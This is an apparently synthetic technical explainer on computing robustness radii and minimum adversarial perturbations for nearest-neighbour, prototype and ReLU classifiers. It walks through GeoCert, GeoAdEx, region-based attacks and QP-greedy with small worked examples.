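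In the example with the corner at (1, 1), both constraints start with a shortfall of 2. The solver raises one multiplier to 2/4 = 0.5, which moves δ to (1, 0) and proves that the distance is at least 1, the same as the bisector bound. The other constraint still has a shortfall of 2, so the solver raises its multiplier to 0.5 as well. This moves δ to (1, 1), removes the remaining shortfall, and raises the proven lower bound to √2. Two steps are enough because the bisectors are at right angles. When they are not, correcting one constraint can change the shortfall in another, and the solver may have to adjust the same multiplier several times.

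In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared greedy coordinate ascent with three standard solvers, SCS, CVXOPT and ECOS, keeping the sorting and screening the same. They used only a tenth of the MNIST training set because the standard solvers had difficulty with larger programs. Greedy coordinate ascent was more than 60 times faster, but this advantage depends on the solution touching few bisectors.

### The plane example, and stopping early

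In the plane example, the attack sorts (1.5, 1) first because that point is slightly nearer to the input than (0, −2). It has no adversarial point yet, so it solves the program for (1.5, 1) and gets 0.75. The bisector bound for (0, −2) is 0.5, which is less than 0.75, so the attack cannot skip the second program. It solves that program too and gets 0.5, the robustness radius.

In the opposite order, the first program gives 0.5. The bound for (1.5, 1) is 0.75, so the attack skips that program and finishes with the same answer. A bad order makes the attack slower but cannot make the result wrong, as long as the attack solves or screens every program.

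The attack can also stop before the end of the sorted list and return the best adversarial point found so far, which makes it approximate. QP-1 stops after the first program and QP-10 after the first ten. In the plane example, QP-10 solves both programs and returns a point at distance 0.5, while QP-1 returns one at 0.75, which is 50% farther. On the 100 MNIST inputs, QP-10's average distance matched the exact attack's to three decimal places.

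### Tighter bounds from the limits on pixel values

The closest point with another label may not be a possible input. Take an image with two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The input is (0, 0), the own-class point is (0.5, 0.5) and the other-class point is (1, 0). The bisector between the own-class and other-class points is 0.354 from the input, but its closest point is (0.25, −0.25), and no pixel can have negative brightness. The closest point an attacker could use is (0.5, 0), at distance 0.5.

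Voráček and Hein added these limits, called box constraints, both to the programs and to the bisector bounds. They tested the change in 2022 on a nearest-prototype classifier for MNIST with 4,000 learned prototypes. Against l2 attacks, the average over the test set was as follows:

| Quantity | Average l2 distance |
|---|---|
| Half the gap between the nearest other-class and own-class distances | 0.39 |
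| Bisector bound without box constraints | 1.86 |
| Bisector bound with box constraints | 1.96 |
| Exact radius with box constraints | 1.99 |

The box constraints closed most of the gap left by the bisector bound. However, this classifier was trained to maximise a bisector bound, so the bounds may be looser for a classifier that stores ordinary training points.

Sometimes the attack can use the bound to avoid solving any programs. The overall lower bound is the distance from the input to the closest allowed point on the bisector of one pair of prototypes, a and b. If that point is also at least as close to b as to every other own-class prototype, it is adversarial, and the search can stop because no adversarial point can be closer than the lower bound. This happened for 32.6% of the correctly classified MNIST inputs, and the rest needed an average of 1.77 programs each. For an earlier prototype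 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the check was enough for 73.0% of the correctly classified inputs, and the rest needed an average of 1.35 programs each.

Their version also starts with the other-class prototype that has the smallest bisector bound, instead of the one nearest to the input. To reduce computation, it calculates each bound using only the nearest own-class prototype. In the plane example, this puts (0, −2) first and avoids the wasted program. Because the dual function gives a valid bound at every step of the solver, the attack abandons a program as soon as that bound exceeds the best distance so far.

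### Other distances and larger k

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, extended the method to Mahalanobis distances, which are Euclidean distances measured after a linear transformation of the features. Bisectors remain flat, so the attack can sort, screen and solve as before, with a slightly different formula for the bisector distance. The exact radii showed that classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary inputs differed greatly in robustness. On MNIST, 1-NN with plain Euclidean distance had an error rate of 3.3%, which rose to 27.4% under l2 attacks of size 1. With a distance learned by LMNN, a popular method that aims only at accuracy, the error rate was 3.2% without attacks and 99.9% with them. The paper's method, which trains the distance to increase the bisector bound, had rates of 2.4% and 22.2%.

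The bounds are harder to use when a deep network precedes the classifier, because they then apply to distances between the network's outputs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if the network stretches distances near the input by at most a factor L, a robustness radius of ε in the output space guarantees a radius of ε/L in the input space. Their training method penalises violations of that limit only at randomly sampled points, so the robustness they report is measured rather than guaranteed.

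For k above 1, the number of programs grows quickly with k. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (2023) presents techniques that considerably speed up the exact search, but describes it as still very challenging computationally.

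## How does a search that expands outward reach the closest adversarial region first?

For k above 1, the plain exact attack on a k-NN classifier spends most of its time on candidate regions that are empty or far from the input. A search that starts at the input and moves outward from region to region never enters an empty one and can stop before reaching the distant ones. Jordan and colleagues introduced this kind of search for ReLU networks in 2019 as GeoCert. Sitawarin and colleagues adapted it to k-NN classifiers as GeoAdEx, presented in 2021.

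### From one region to the next

The search keeps track of its frontier, the facets that separate the regions it has visited from those it has not. It stores them in a priority queue, a list that always returns its smallest entry first, in this case the facet nearest to the input. An adversarial facet is one with an adversarial region behind it. The steps are:

1. Find the region that contains the input, mark it as visited, and put its facets in the queue with their distances from the input.
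2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If the facet is adversarial, stop. Its closest point is a closest adversarial point.
4. Otherwise look at the region behind the facet. If it is new, mark it as visited and add its other facets to the queue. Then go back to step 2.

The distance to a facet is the distance to its closest point. The search finds that point by solving a convex program like the one for a whole region, with one added equation that keeps the point on the facet's hyperplane.

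In the line example, the input 0.5 lies in the cell of {0, 1, 2}. This cell has one facet, at 2.25, so the queue starts with one distance, 1.75. The search removes that facet and finds the cell of {1, 2, 4.5} behind it, which also has the label A. The new cell's other facet, at 3, goes into the queue with distance 2.5. The search removes this facet next, finds an adversarial cell behind it, labelled B, and returns 2.5 as the robustness radius. It never examines the fourth cell or any of the 16 empty candidates.

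In the plane example, the input's own cell has two facets, at distances 0.5 and 0.75. Both are adversarial, so the first facet removed gives the radius, 0.5. The order of the training points does not affect this search, though it made the sorted 1-NN attack solve an extra program.

A ReLU network can assign different labels to points in the same region, so whenever the search enters a region, it also measures the distance to any part of the decision boundary inside it and treats that part as an adversarial facet. Barring coincidences in the weights, exactly one hidden unit switches on or off at each of the other facets, so a region has at most as many of these facets as the network has hidden units.

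### Regions that fit face to face

The search works only if the regions form a polyhedral complex, which is a collection of convex polyhedra in which any two that meet share a complete face of both, such as a whole facet, edge or corner. Square tiles in a grid form a complex, but bricks in staggered rows do not, because the top of one brick touches half of each of the two bricks above it. The boxes of a single decision tree can fail in the same way. If the tree splits on the first feature and then splits only the right half on the second, the right side of the left box borders two different boxes.

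In a complex, each facet has at most one region on either side, so "the region behind it" is unambiguous. The outer boundary of any group of regions also consists of whole facets, and Jordan and colleagues prove that it has at most as many facets as there are inequalities describing the regions. If the polyhedra can overlap freely, the boundary can have far more pieces. For example, ten slabs in three-dimensional space, each the gap between two parallel planes, have only 20 sides in total, but nine thin slabs can cut one side of the tenth into 46 separate pieces. In n dimensions, the number of pieces can grow like the number of slabs to the power n − 1.

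Order-k Voronoi cells form a complex. *A Simple Algorithm for Higher-order Delaunay Mosaics and Alpha Shapes* (Edelsbrunner and Osang, 2020) represents each order-k cell by the average of its k training points, and a similar idea gives a short proof. A point z lies in the cell of a set Q of k training points when the sum of its squared distances to the members of Q is no larger than the sum for any other set of k training points. The term k‖z‖² appears in every sum and cancels, which leaves one linear function f_Q for each set. The cell of Q is therefore the region where f_Q is smallest. The cells of two sets Q and R can meet only where f_Q = f_R. Since f_Q ≤ f_R throughout the cell of Q, the points in that cell where the two functions are equal form a face of it, and by symmetry they also form a face of the cell of R.

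For ReLU networks, Jordan and colleagues add the hidden units one at a time. Each new unit cuts the existing regions where its weighted sum is zero. The cuts are flat because the sum is linear on each region, and the cuts in two neighbouring regions match on their shared face because the sum is continuous. Each step therefore turns a complex into a finer one.

### Why the first adversarial facet is the closest

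For the proof, suppose the search has visited some regions, none of them adversarial, and let y be any point outside them. The line segment from the input x to y starts in a visited region, so it must leave the visited regions at some point p on their outer boundary. The queue holds every facet of that boundary, including one that contains p. Since p is between x and y, it is no farther from x than y is. The queue therefore always contains a facet at least as close to x as any point outside the visited regions.

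Suppose the search removes a facet at distance d from the queue. Since d was the smallest distance in the queue, every point outside the visited regions is at least d away. The facets of the region behind the removed facet lie outside the visited regions, except for points on the shared boundary, which are also at least d away. So every facet the search then adds to the queue is at distance d or more, and the distances never decrease from one removal to the next.

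Adversarial points lie outside the visited regions, so none of them is closer than d. If the removed facet is adversarial, its closest point is an adversarial point at distance d, so the radius is d.

This argument requires only that the distance from x never decreases along a straight line leading away from x, which holds for every norm, not just the Euclidean one. Jordan and colleagues call this property ray-monotonicity. Sitawarin and colleagues prove their search correct by checking that the cells form a complex and that Euclidean distance has this property, so the GeoCert proof applies unchanged.

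### Stopping early

A search that runs out of time still gives two bounds on the radius. The distance to the last facet it removed from the queue is a lower bound, because no adversarial point can be closer. The distance to the nearest adversarial facet it has found is an upper bound, even if that facet is still in the queue. In the line example, a search that stops after entering its second cell has removed a facet at 1.75 and found an adversarial one at 2.5, so the radius lies between those distances. An exhaustive attack that stops halfway gives only the upper bound, because a region it has not examined might be closer.

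Two facets can leave the queue at the same distance, for example when they share a corner that is the closest point of both. Sitawarin and colleagues state that the distances strictly increase, which is slightly too strong, but the lower bound requires only that they never decrease.

The lower bound starts out weak when the input's region is small. For networks, Jordan and colleagues strengthen it by sorting the facets differently. Let g(z) be the lead of the present label's score over another label's score, and suppose the lead changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit. Then no point within g(z)/L of z can have lost the lead. The search can use

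‖x − z‖ + g(z)/L

in place of the distance, taking the smallest value over all the other labels and then over the points z of the facet. On an adversarial facet the lead is zero, so the value there is the ordinary distance. Along a straight line from x, the first term grows by one for each unit of movement and the second falls by at most one, so the sum never decreases and the proof still holds.

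The network from the first section has a single hidden unit, h = max(0, z − 1), and assigns label B when h exceeds 2. Suppose A's lead is 2 − h, so that L = 1, and the input is 0. Sorted by distance, the search first removes the facet at z = 1, which proves only that the radius is at least 1. With the new priority, the same facet has the value 1 + 2 = 3, which is already the exact radius. The improvement depends on a good value for L, but computing the best one is NP-hard, so the search uses an overestimate, which makes the second term smaller. Each facet also requires solving one convex program for every other label.

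### Finding the neighbours of an order-k cell

The weights of a ReLU network directly give the list of possible facets, but for k-NN the search has to determine which cells border the current one. Sitawarin and colleagues consider three ways to do this.

**Building the whole diagram.** With the order-k Voronoi diagram already computed, the search can simply look up each cell's neighbours. In the plane this is realistic. According to Edelsbrunner and Osang, the number of cells there is on the order of k(n − k), which for 3-NN and 10,000 training points means tens of thousands of cells, compared with 1.67 × 10^11 candidates. In d dimensions, however, the total size of the diagrams up to order k, including their corners and edges, can reach the order of

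k^⌈(d+1)/2⌉ · n^⌊(d+1)/2⌋.

With 20 features, that is n to the tenth power. The computation is worthwhile only when the dataset is small and has few features, and there are many inputs to attack.

Every facet lies on the bisector between the point that leaves the set and the point that enters, so a cell has k(n − k) candidate bisectors. The search tests each one to see whether part of it borders the cell. In the line example, the cell of {0, 1, 2} has nine candidate bisectors, and only the one at 2.25 borders the cell.

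This method requires no preparation, but it can need many tests. For 3-NN with 10,000 training points, each cell has 29,991 candidate bisectors. If the search had to visit 1,000 cells and each test took a millisecond, it would run for more than eight hours, compared with five years for the exhaustive attack. The number of cells depends on the data, since the search has to enter every cell closer to the input than the radius, and it can be very large for an input deep inside its own class.

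The third method shortens the list with a theorem about order-1 neighbours. Two training points are order-1 neighbours if their ordinary (k = 1) Voronoi cells share a facet. When the search crosses from one order-k cell to the next, the training point that enters the set is always an order-1 neighbour of at least one of the k points in the old set.

When k is at least 2, the entering point b is the kth nearest training point to a position just past the facet, and the k − 1 points that stayed in the set are all nearer. Deleting those k − 1 points from the training set would make b the nearest remaining point, so b's order-1 cell would grow to include the position. A cell grows only when it loses a point whose bisector forms one of its sides, so at least one of the deleted points must have been an order-1 neighbour of b. When k = 1, the cells on either side of the facet are order-1 neighbours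 by definition.

Sitawarin and colleagues prove the theorem by a similar deletion, but database search researchers had long used a closely related result. *VoR-Tree* (Sharifzadeh and Shahabi, 2010) finds the nearest points to a location one by one, using the fact that the kth nearest is always an order-1 neighbour of one of the first k − 1. *Manifold k-NN* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to 2004 work by Kolahdouzan and Shahabi.

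If no training point has more than ℓ order-1 neighbours, the search needs to test at most k²ℓ bisectors for each cell. On a line, a point's neighbours are directly to its left and right, so only 4.5 can enter the cell of {0, 1, 2}, which leaves three bisectors to test instead of nine. In the plane, training points have fewer than six order-1 neighbours on average, so a typical cell in the 3-NN example would need about 50 tests instead of 29,991.

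The saving shrinks as the number of features grows. *On the Size of Chromatic Delaunay Mosaics* (2022) notes that for uniformly random points in a cube of fixed dimension, the order-1 diagram has an expected size proportional to n, far below the worst case. But with many features, a training point can have many order-1 neighbours, and finding them becomes a bottleneck itself. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore test all the bisectors for k = 1. For larger k, they use only a restricted list of neighbours, which gives up the guarantee.

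### Testing whether a bisector carries a facet

The program that measures the distance to a facet also shows whether the facet exists. It finds the closest point that lies both in the cell and on the bisector. If the bisector does not intersect the cell, the program has no solution and the value of its dual problem grows without limit.

The line example shows how this happens. The cell of {0, 1, 2} contains everything up to 2.25, and the bisector of 2 and 4.5 is at 3.25. From the input 0.5, the change δ would have to be at least 2.75 to reach the bisector and at most 1.75 to stay in the cell. With the multiplier μ for the first condition and λ for the second, the dual function is

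D(μ, λ) = 2.75μ − 1.75λ − ½(μ − λ)².

Setting both multipliers to the same number t gives D = t, so D has no upper bound. GeoAdEx uses greedy coordinate ascent, the solver from the 1-NN attack of Wang and colleagues. Here its first step raises D to 3.78 by satisfying the first condition, but this violates the second. Correcting the second violates the first again, and each further step raises D by 0.5.

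The solver has to stop at some point, so GeoAdEx accepts a bisector only if the dual value settles quickly, the solution satisfies all the constraints, and every positive multiplier belongs to a constraint that holds with equality. The guarantee assumes that these checks give the right answer. If the search rejected a real facet because the solver converged slowly on it, the search might never enter the region behind that facet.

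### Discarding distant facets

Once the search has found an adversarial point at distance U, it can skip every facet farther away than U, because the straight path to any closer adversarial point crosses only facets closer than U.

GeoAdEx compares U with the same two lower bounds as the 1-NN attacks: the distance to the whole bisector and the dual value that the solver has reached so far. Either bound can rule out a bisector before the search has determined whether that bisector contains a facet. In the last example, U = 2.5 and the bisector is 2.75 from the input, so the first bound is enough to rule it out.

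GeoCert adds a similar test for images. It takes the box of allowed pixel values, shrinks it to values within U of the original pixels, and computes the smallest and largest values of a·z on that box. If b is not between them, the hyperplane a·z = b misses the box, and the search can skip the facet without solving an optimization problem.

A smaller U removes more facets, so it helps to run a fast attack before the search begins. GeoAdEx starts from the attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), which replaces the classifier with a smooth approximation and follows its gradient. GeoCert runs a gradient attack from several random starting points, then moves each adversarial point closer to the input by binary search along the line between them.

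The second idea also works in the line example. The training point 5 has the label B, and a binary search between it and the input converges to 3, so U is just above 2.5 before the outward search starts. The outward search can then discard five of the nine bisectors in each of the two cells it visits. The starting attack has found practically the best point, and the outward search only has to prove it. When the queue is empty, or the next facet is at least U away, U is the radius.

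Sitawarin and colleagues found that the starting attack reduced the total running time of the approximate version of GeoAdEx with k = 3 by between 2% and 75%, depending on the dataset. One of the largest reductions was on Fourclass, a dataset with two features, where 4 inputs reached the 100-second time limit with the starting attack and 43 did without it. A slow starting attack can take more time than it saves. On the Diabetes dataset, the best results came when the starting attack used between 4% and 35% of the total running time.

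### Fewer and cheaper programs

Later work on ReLU networks kept the outward search but reduced the computation needed to measure facets. GeoCert may measure the distance to the same region several times, once from each neighbour it visits, and every program includes the constraints of all the hidden units. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses the fact that a network's layers divide space in stages. The first layer cuts it into large regions, the second cuts each of those into smaller ones, and so on.

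LayerCert, the method of Lim and colleagues, searches outward among the large regions and divides a region only when it is next in the search order. Programs for first-layer regions need only the first layer's constraints, and each region's distance is computed only once. Lim and colleagues prove that LayerCert visits the complete regions in the same order as GeoCert, apart from ties. They also show that, barring a tie at the final distance, LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert, and that each program it solves corresponds to a GeoCert program that includes all of its constraints.

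*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids the programs. Its search checks whether any adversarial point lies within a given distance ε, and it measures the distance to each facet's whole hyperplane instead of to the facet. This never overestimates the distance, so the search may enter some regions unnecessarily but never misses one within ε. If the search empties its queue without meeting a decision boundary, the label is provably constant within ε.

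If the hyperplane of a decision boundary is within ε but its closest point still has the original label, the true boundary may or may not come within ε elsewhere in the region. The method cannot determine which without solving an optimization program, so it returns "unknown" unless it later finds an adversarial point in another region.

A variant with a priority queue gives a lower bound on the radius. Distances to hyperplanes, unlike distances to facets, can leave the queue in the wrong order, because a newly entered region may have a facet that is far from the input but lies on a hyperplane that passes close to it. Each value at the front of the queue is still a lower bound, so the variant keeps the largest one so far.

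## What is missed when only regions around nearby training points are searched?

An outward search may have to pass through many regions before it meets an adversarial one. The approximate region-based attack of Yang and colleagues uses the training data to jump straight to regions that are likely to be adversarial. It has one setting, s′, the number of training points to try:

1. Among the training points whose label differs from f(x), take the s′ nearest to the input.
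2. Find the region that contains each of these training points.
3. Solve one convex program per region to find its closest point to the input.
4. Return the closest of these points.

The second step takes little computation. For k-NN, the region that contains a training point b is the order-k cell of b and its k − 1 nearest other training points. For a tree ensemble, the attack finds the region by running b through every tree and recording the leaves it reaches. Each region contains at least the training point that led to it, so the attack never solves a program for an empty region. If several training points share a region, there are fewer than s′ programs to solve.

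Searching only s′ regions instead of all s reduces the running time from s · poly(m, d) to s′ · poly(m, d). Yang and colleagues set s′ to 50 for 3-NN and to 100 for random forests. For the 3-NN example with 10,000 training points, searching 50 regions cuts the estimated time from five years to a twentieth of a second, although the program solved for each region is no smaller.

### Why nearness is a reasonable guide

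A training point b lies in its own region, so the region can't be farther from the input than b is. A region can also be near when its training point is distant, but for 1-NN there is a limit to how near.

Let d_a be the distance from the input to the nearest own-class training point. By the half-gap argument from the first section, the cell of an other-class point at distance D is at least

(D − d_a)/2

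away. Once the attack has found an adversarial point at distance U, it can ignore every other-class point farther away than 2U + d_a. (This assumes that the attack measures the change in the l2 norm, the same distance the classifier uses.)

In the plane example, an attack with s′ = 1 selects (1.5, 1), the nearer of the two other-class points, and returns a distance of 0.75. Because the own-class point is at distance 1, this result rules out only training points more than 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 away. The point (0, −2) is at distance 2, and its cell is closer, at 0.5. An attack with a fixed s′ stops without checking whether the next training point's cell could be closer.

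Yang and colleagues rank the training points in the norm that measures the attack, so the choice of norm can change which region is searched first. In the l1 norm, (0, −2) is at distance 2 and (1.5, 1) is at distance 2.5. With s′ = 1, an l1 attack on the same classifier would pick (0, −2) and return the correct radius, again 0.5.

The error can be much larger than in the plane example. For example, an input at 0 on a line might have an own-class point at 1 and other-class points at 1.2 and −1.3. The nearest other-class point, at 1.2, is behind the own-class point, and its cell starts at 1.1. The cell of the point at −1.3 starts at −0.15, so the radius is 0.15. With s′ = 1, the attack searches only the first of these cells and returns a distance of 1.1, more than seven times the radius. Moving both other-class points closer to distance 1 from the input can make this ratio arbitrarily large.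 A larger s′ does not prevent the error if enough other-class points are clustered behind the own-class point, since 50 of them would use up all 50 programs.

The approximate attack rarely does this badly on real data. On the nine datasets Yang and colleagues tried, its average distance for 1-NN was within 5% of the exact attack's. Wang and colleagues rely on the same tendency when they sort their programs by the distance to the training point. Their QP-10 is similar to this attack with s′ = 10, but has a small advantage because each of its programs compares b only with points of the input's own class, so it can also return a point in a neighbouring adversarial cell if that is closer.

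For 1-NN, a large enough s′ always makes the attack exact. Every Voronoi cell contains its own training point, so when s′ reaches the number of other-class training points, the attack searches every adversarial cell.

### Cells that contain no training point

For larger k, an adversarial cell need not contain any training point, and then no value of s′ will find it. The line example has such a cell. Its 3-NN classifier has training points at 0 (A), 1 (A), 2 (B), 4.5 (A), 5 (B) and 6.4 (B), and the input is 0.5, with the label A. The closest adversarial cell runs from 3 to 4.2, and none of the six training points is between those numbers. The other adversarial cell, from 4.2 upwards, contains 4.5, 5 and 6.4. The attack reaches this second cell through the B points 5 and 6.4 and returns its near edge, at a distance of 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. The robustness radius is 2.5. (The third B point, at 2,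 causes a separate problem, described below.)

Searching only around nearby training points fails here for a different reason than in the plane example. The set {2, 4.5, 5} determines the cell from 3 to 4.2, but all three points lie outside that cell. Nearby training points are still a good guide to which sets of neighbours matter, but to use them fully, an attack would have to try combinations of training points as well as the cells that contain them.

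In this example, the binary search that GeoCert uses to improve its starting attack would correct the error, since the label stays B from 4.2 back to 3. But the search helps only when the line back to the input passes through an adversarial region that the attack skipped. In the plane example, every point between the input and (0.75, 0) has the original label, so the search can't find a closer adversarial point. With many features, the line can easily miss a small cell off to one side.

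The share of cells that the attack can reach shrinks quickly as k grows. Australian, a dataset of credit applications that both Yang and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues used, has 490 training points. For k = 3 there are about 19.5 million sets of three, each a candidate cell. The attack can search at most one cell for each other-class training point, so fewer than 490:

| k | Candidate cells with 490 training points | Cells the attack can search |
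|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | fewer than 490 |
| 3 | 19.5 million | fewer than 490 |
| 5 | 231 billion | fewer than 490 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^15 | fewer than 490 |

The omissions in the first row are harmless, because for k = 1 the cells left out have the input's own label. The other rows overstate the loss somewhat, since many candidates are empty and many of the rest are not adversarial or are far from the input. But even in the plane, where the number of nonempty cells is modest, 3-NN with 10,000 training points has tens of thousands of them, and at most 10,000 can contain a training point.

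Sitawarin and colleagues reached this limit in 2021, when they gave several attacks increasing amounts of time on three datasets. For the attack of Yang and colleagues, they kept doubling the number of regions, its only setting. On Australian and on Diabetes, which has 568 training points, the attack ran out of regions to search, so they could not increase its running time any further. They call this a "fundamental flaw" of the heuristic. Even before that point, searching more than the default number of regions almost never reduced the average distance. This fits the line example, where the attack can find nothing more after trying the second-nearest B point.

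### Choosing groups of training points

QP-greedy, the attack that Wang and colleagues designed for k above 1, does not have this limit because it works with groups of training points. With two classes, A and B, and an odd k, changing the label from A to B requires at least (k + 1)/2 of the k nearest training points to come from B. For 3-NN, it is enough that two B points are at least as close to the changed input as every A point except one. Apart from ties, at most one A point can then be among the three nearest. The condition has to exempt one A point because a B majority can include one.

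A complete search would try every pair of B points with every possible exception. QP-greedy makes the choices one at a time:

1. Choose (k + 1)/2 training points from the other class, all with the same label. For k = 3, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the one nearest to the input and pairing it with others in order of their distance from that first point.
2. Solve a quadratic program for the smallest change that brings the whole group at least as close as every own-class point, with no exceptions yet. If the program has no solution, go back and choose another group.
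3. Pick (k − 1)/2 own-class points whose multipliers in that solution are positive, and exempt them.
4. Solve the program again without their constraints and return the result.

Exempting a single own-class point whose multiplier is zero would gain nothing, so the third step only needs to consider points with positive multipliers. A slower version of the attack tries each of these points in turn for every pair.

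The programs in QP-greedy don't mention where the training points lie, so their solutions can fall in cells that contain none. In the line example it does reach the cell from 3 to 4.2, though not at the closest point. There are three possible pairs of B points. The table gives the stretch of the line that satisfies the program, first with no exception and then with an exception for the A point at 4.5:

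| Pair of B points | No exception | 4.5 exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | no solution | from 3 |
| 2 and 6.4 | no solution | from 3.7 |
| 5 and 6.4 | from 5.45 | from 3.7 |

The best pair is 2 and 5, which gives the true border at 3. QP-greedy tries this pair first but rejects it because, without an exemption for 4.5, the input would have to be both below 3.25 to be closer to 2 than to 4.5 and above 4.75 to be closer to 5 than to 4.5. The second pair fails in the same way. Only the pair 5 and 6.4 passes, because both points are on the same side of 4.5. The constraint between 6.4 and 4.5 stops the input at 5.45, so the attack exempts 4.5, solves again and gets 3.7.

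The adversarial distance is then 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2, which is less than the 3.7 from the attack of Yang and colleagues but still 28% above the radius. At the returned point, the three nearest training points are 4.5, 5 and 2. The program moved the input until the point at 6.4 was as close as the A point at 1, although the point at 2 already provided the second B vote.

The mistake comes from testing a group before allowing it any exceptions. The test wrongly rejects groups whose members lie on different sides of an own-class point, and such groups are probably common where the classes mix. A search that specified the exempt point from the start would find the radius here, but it would have to solve more programs. This attack also hardly improved when Sitawarin and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of trials and neighbours it considers. It still had groups left to try, and they attributed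 the lack of progress to the attack searching more cells in no particular order.

### Does every region searched have another label?

An attack that misses the closest region still gives a valid upper bound on the radius if the point it returns has a label other than f(x). Yang and colleagues argue that their attack always returns such a point, because each region it searches contains a training point whose label differs from f(x), and the classifier gives every point in a region the same label.

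The argument assumes that the classifier assigns the chosen training point its training label. For 1-NN this is true unless two identical training points have different labels, since every training point is its own nearest neighbour. For larger k, a training point's neighbours can outvote it. In the line example, the three training points nearest to 2 are 2 itself, 1 and 0. Their labels are B, A and A, so the classifier labels the point A even though its training label is B.

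The attack then fails if it is followed exactly as described. The point at 2 is the nearest B point to the input, so it comes first for any s′. Its region is the cell of {0, 1, 2}, which contains the input, so the closest point in the region is the input itself, at distance 0. No other region can contain a closer point, so the attack returns the input unchanged, with the label A, as its best adversarial point.

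The failure is harder to notice when an outvoted training point lies in some other region with the label f(x). The program then returns a point that is at a plausible distance but still labeled f(x). The reported distance can be smaller than the robustness radius, which would make the classifier look less robust than it is.

Such training points are probably not rare near the input. A point of another class close to a correctly classified input often sits among points of the input's class, where it is most likely to be outvoted. Sitawarin and colleagues report that 3-NN mislabelled about 29% of test inputs on Covtype, a forest-cover dataset, and about 25% on Diabetes. The rate for training points should be lower because each one votes for its own label, but with k = 3, two neighbours are enough to outvote it.

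The attack can fix this problem with one extra prediction per region, by classifying the selected training point and skipping its region if the predicted label is f(x). It can also select training points by the classifier's label from the start, which adds regions that the original rule misses. In the line example, the point at 4.5 has the label A in the training data, but the classifier labels it B because its three nearest training points are 4.5, 5 and 6.4. The original rule skips this point, which does no harm here because 5 and 6.4 are in the same cell, but elsewhere such a point could be the only training point in an adversarial cell.

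The UCSD ML blog post about the work, *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, describes the selection in a way that avoids the gap. In its description, the approximate attack keeps only the adversarial regions that contain at least one training point and searches them in order of that point's distance from the input. Under this description, the region's label determines whether it is searched, and the point at 2 never enters the search. The paper also presents the approximate attack as a restriction of the exact one, which considers only adversarial regions, so the error may be in the description of the method rather than in the method itself.

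The README of the public code, which Yang and colleagues last updated in November 2022, doesn't specify which label the selection uses. It names the class that runs the approximate k-NN attack and gives a command for searching 50 regions with 3-NN. Anyone who reuses the code can test its output by moving each returned point slightly past the border and checking which label the classifier assigns.

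## What does the outward search lose when it checks only some neighbouring regions?

The attack of Yang and colleagues never reaches an adversarial cell that contains no training point. GeoAdEx can reach such a cell by moving between neighbouring cells, but finding those neighbours takes a long time when k is above 1. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore added approximations that let the search handle larger k. For each cell, the approximate version tests only bisectors between training points that are close together. It also stops after 100 seconds per input and returns the best adversarial point found by then.

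### A short list of possible neighbours

When the search enters a cell, it must find which training points could replace one of the cell's k points on the far side of a facet. The exact search considers all the other n − k training points. The approximate search considers only the m training points nearest to each of the k points. Sitawarin and colleagues set m to 20.

The k lists contain at most km points between them, and each of these could replace any of the k points in the cell. That gives at most k · km = k²m bisectors to test. With 10,000 training points and m = 20, the numbers per cell are:

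| k | Bisectors in the exact search | Bisectors in the approximate search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29,991 | 180 |
| 5 | 49,975 | 500 |
| 7 | 69,951 | 980 |

The limit in the last column does not depend on the size of the training set. The actual number of bisectors to test is often lower, because the k points of a cell tend to be close together and their lists overlap. If the three lists of a 3-NN cell were identical, only 20 × 3 = 60 bisectors would need testing.

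The search would lose nothing if it used a complete list of order-1 neighbours, but compiling that list takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Finding the nearest points takes only ordinary distance calculations, which the attacker can do once for the whole training set.

At one millisecond per test, a search through 1,000 cells with 3-NN would take at most three minutes instead of more than eight hours. Three minutes is still longer than the time limit, so the short list alone does not ensure that the search finishes in time.

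The paper defines the list for each point inconsistently. In the text, the list contains the m closest training points outside the cell, but the formula takes the m closest training points and then removes any in the cell.

The difference matters in the line example, where the first cell is {0, 1, 2}. With m = 2, the formula gives no neighbours, because the two points closest to each point in the cell are the other two, and the formula removes the cell's own points. The search therefore ends in the first cell. Under the wording, m = 1 is enough, because 4.5 is the closest outside point to all three. The search then continues as the exact one does and returns the correct radius, 2.5.

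For larger m the two versions are close. At most k − 1 of the points nearest to a member of the cell can be other members, so the formula leaves at least m − k + 1 outside points in each list. With k = 3 and m = 20, that is at least 18. An attacker who follows the formula needs m to be at least k, since otherwise the lists can be empty.

### Missed facets

The search is harmed when a training point shares a facet with a cell but is not near the cell's points. A training point can also be near those points without sharing a facet with the cell, but that case is not the harmful one.

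For example, a 3-NN classifier on a line could have class A training points at 1, 2 and 3 and class B training points at −4, 0, 5 and 6, with the input at 0.5.

| Stretch of the line | Three nearest training points | Label of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| up to −1 | −4, 0, 1 | B |
| −1 to 1.5 | 0, 1, 2 | A |
| 1.5 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A |
| 3 to 4 | 2, 3, 5 | A |
| from 4 | 3, 5, 6 | B |

The closest border with the label B is at −1, so the robustness radius is 1.5. Suppose the search uses m = 1 and the list as described in words. The point at 3 is closer to 0 than the point at −4 is, and it is also the closest outside point to 1 and 2. All three lists therefore contain only 3, and the search never tests the bisector at −1. It moves right, crossing 1.5 and 3, and returns the border at 4. The adversarial distance is 3.5, more than twice the radius. With m = 2, the list for 0 also includes −4, and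 the search returns the correct answer.

The example also shows why the distance to the last facet removed from the queue is no longer a lower bound on the radius. The search removes the facet at 3, which is 2.5 from the input, but the radius is only 1.5. The proof of this bound and the proof that the first adversarial facet is the closest one both require the queue to hold every facet on the outer boundary of the visited cells. The facet at −1 was never in the queue, and one missed facet is enough to invalidate both results. An empty queue doesn't prove anything either, as the formula's empty lists in the line example show.

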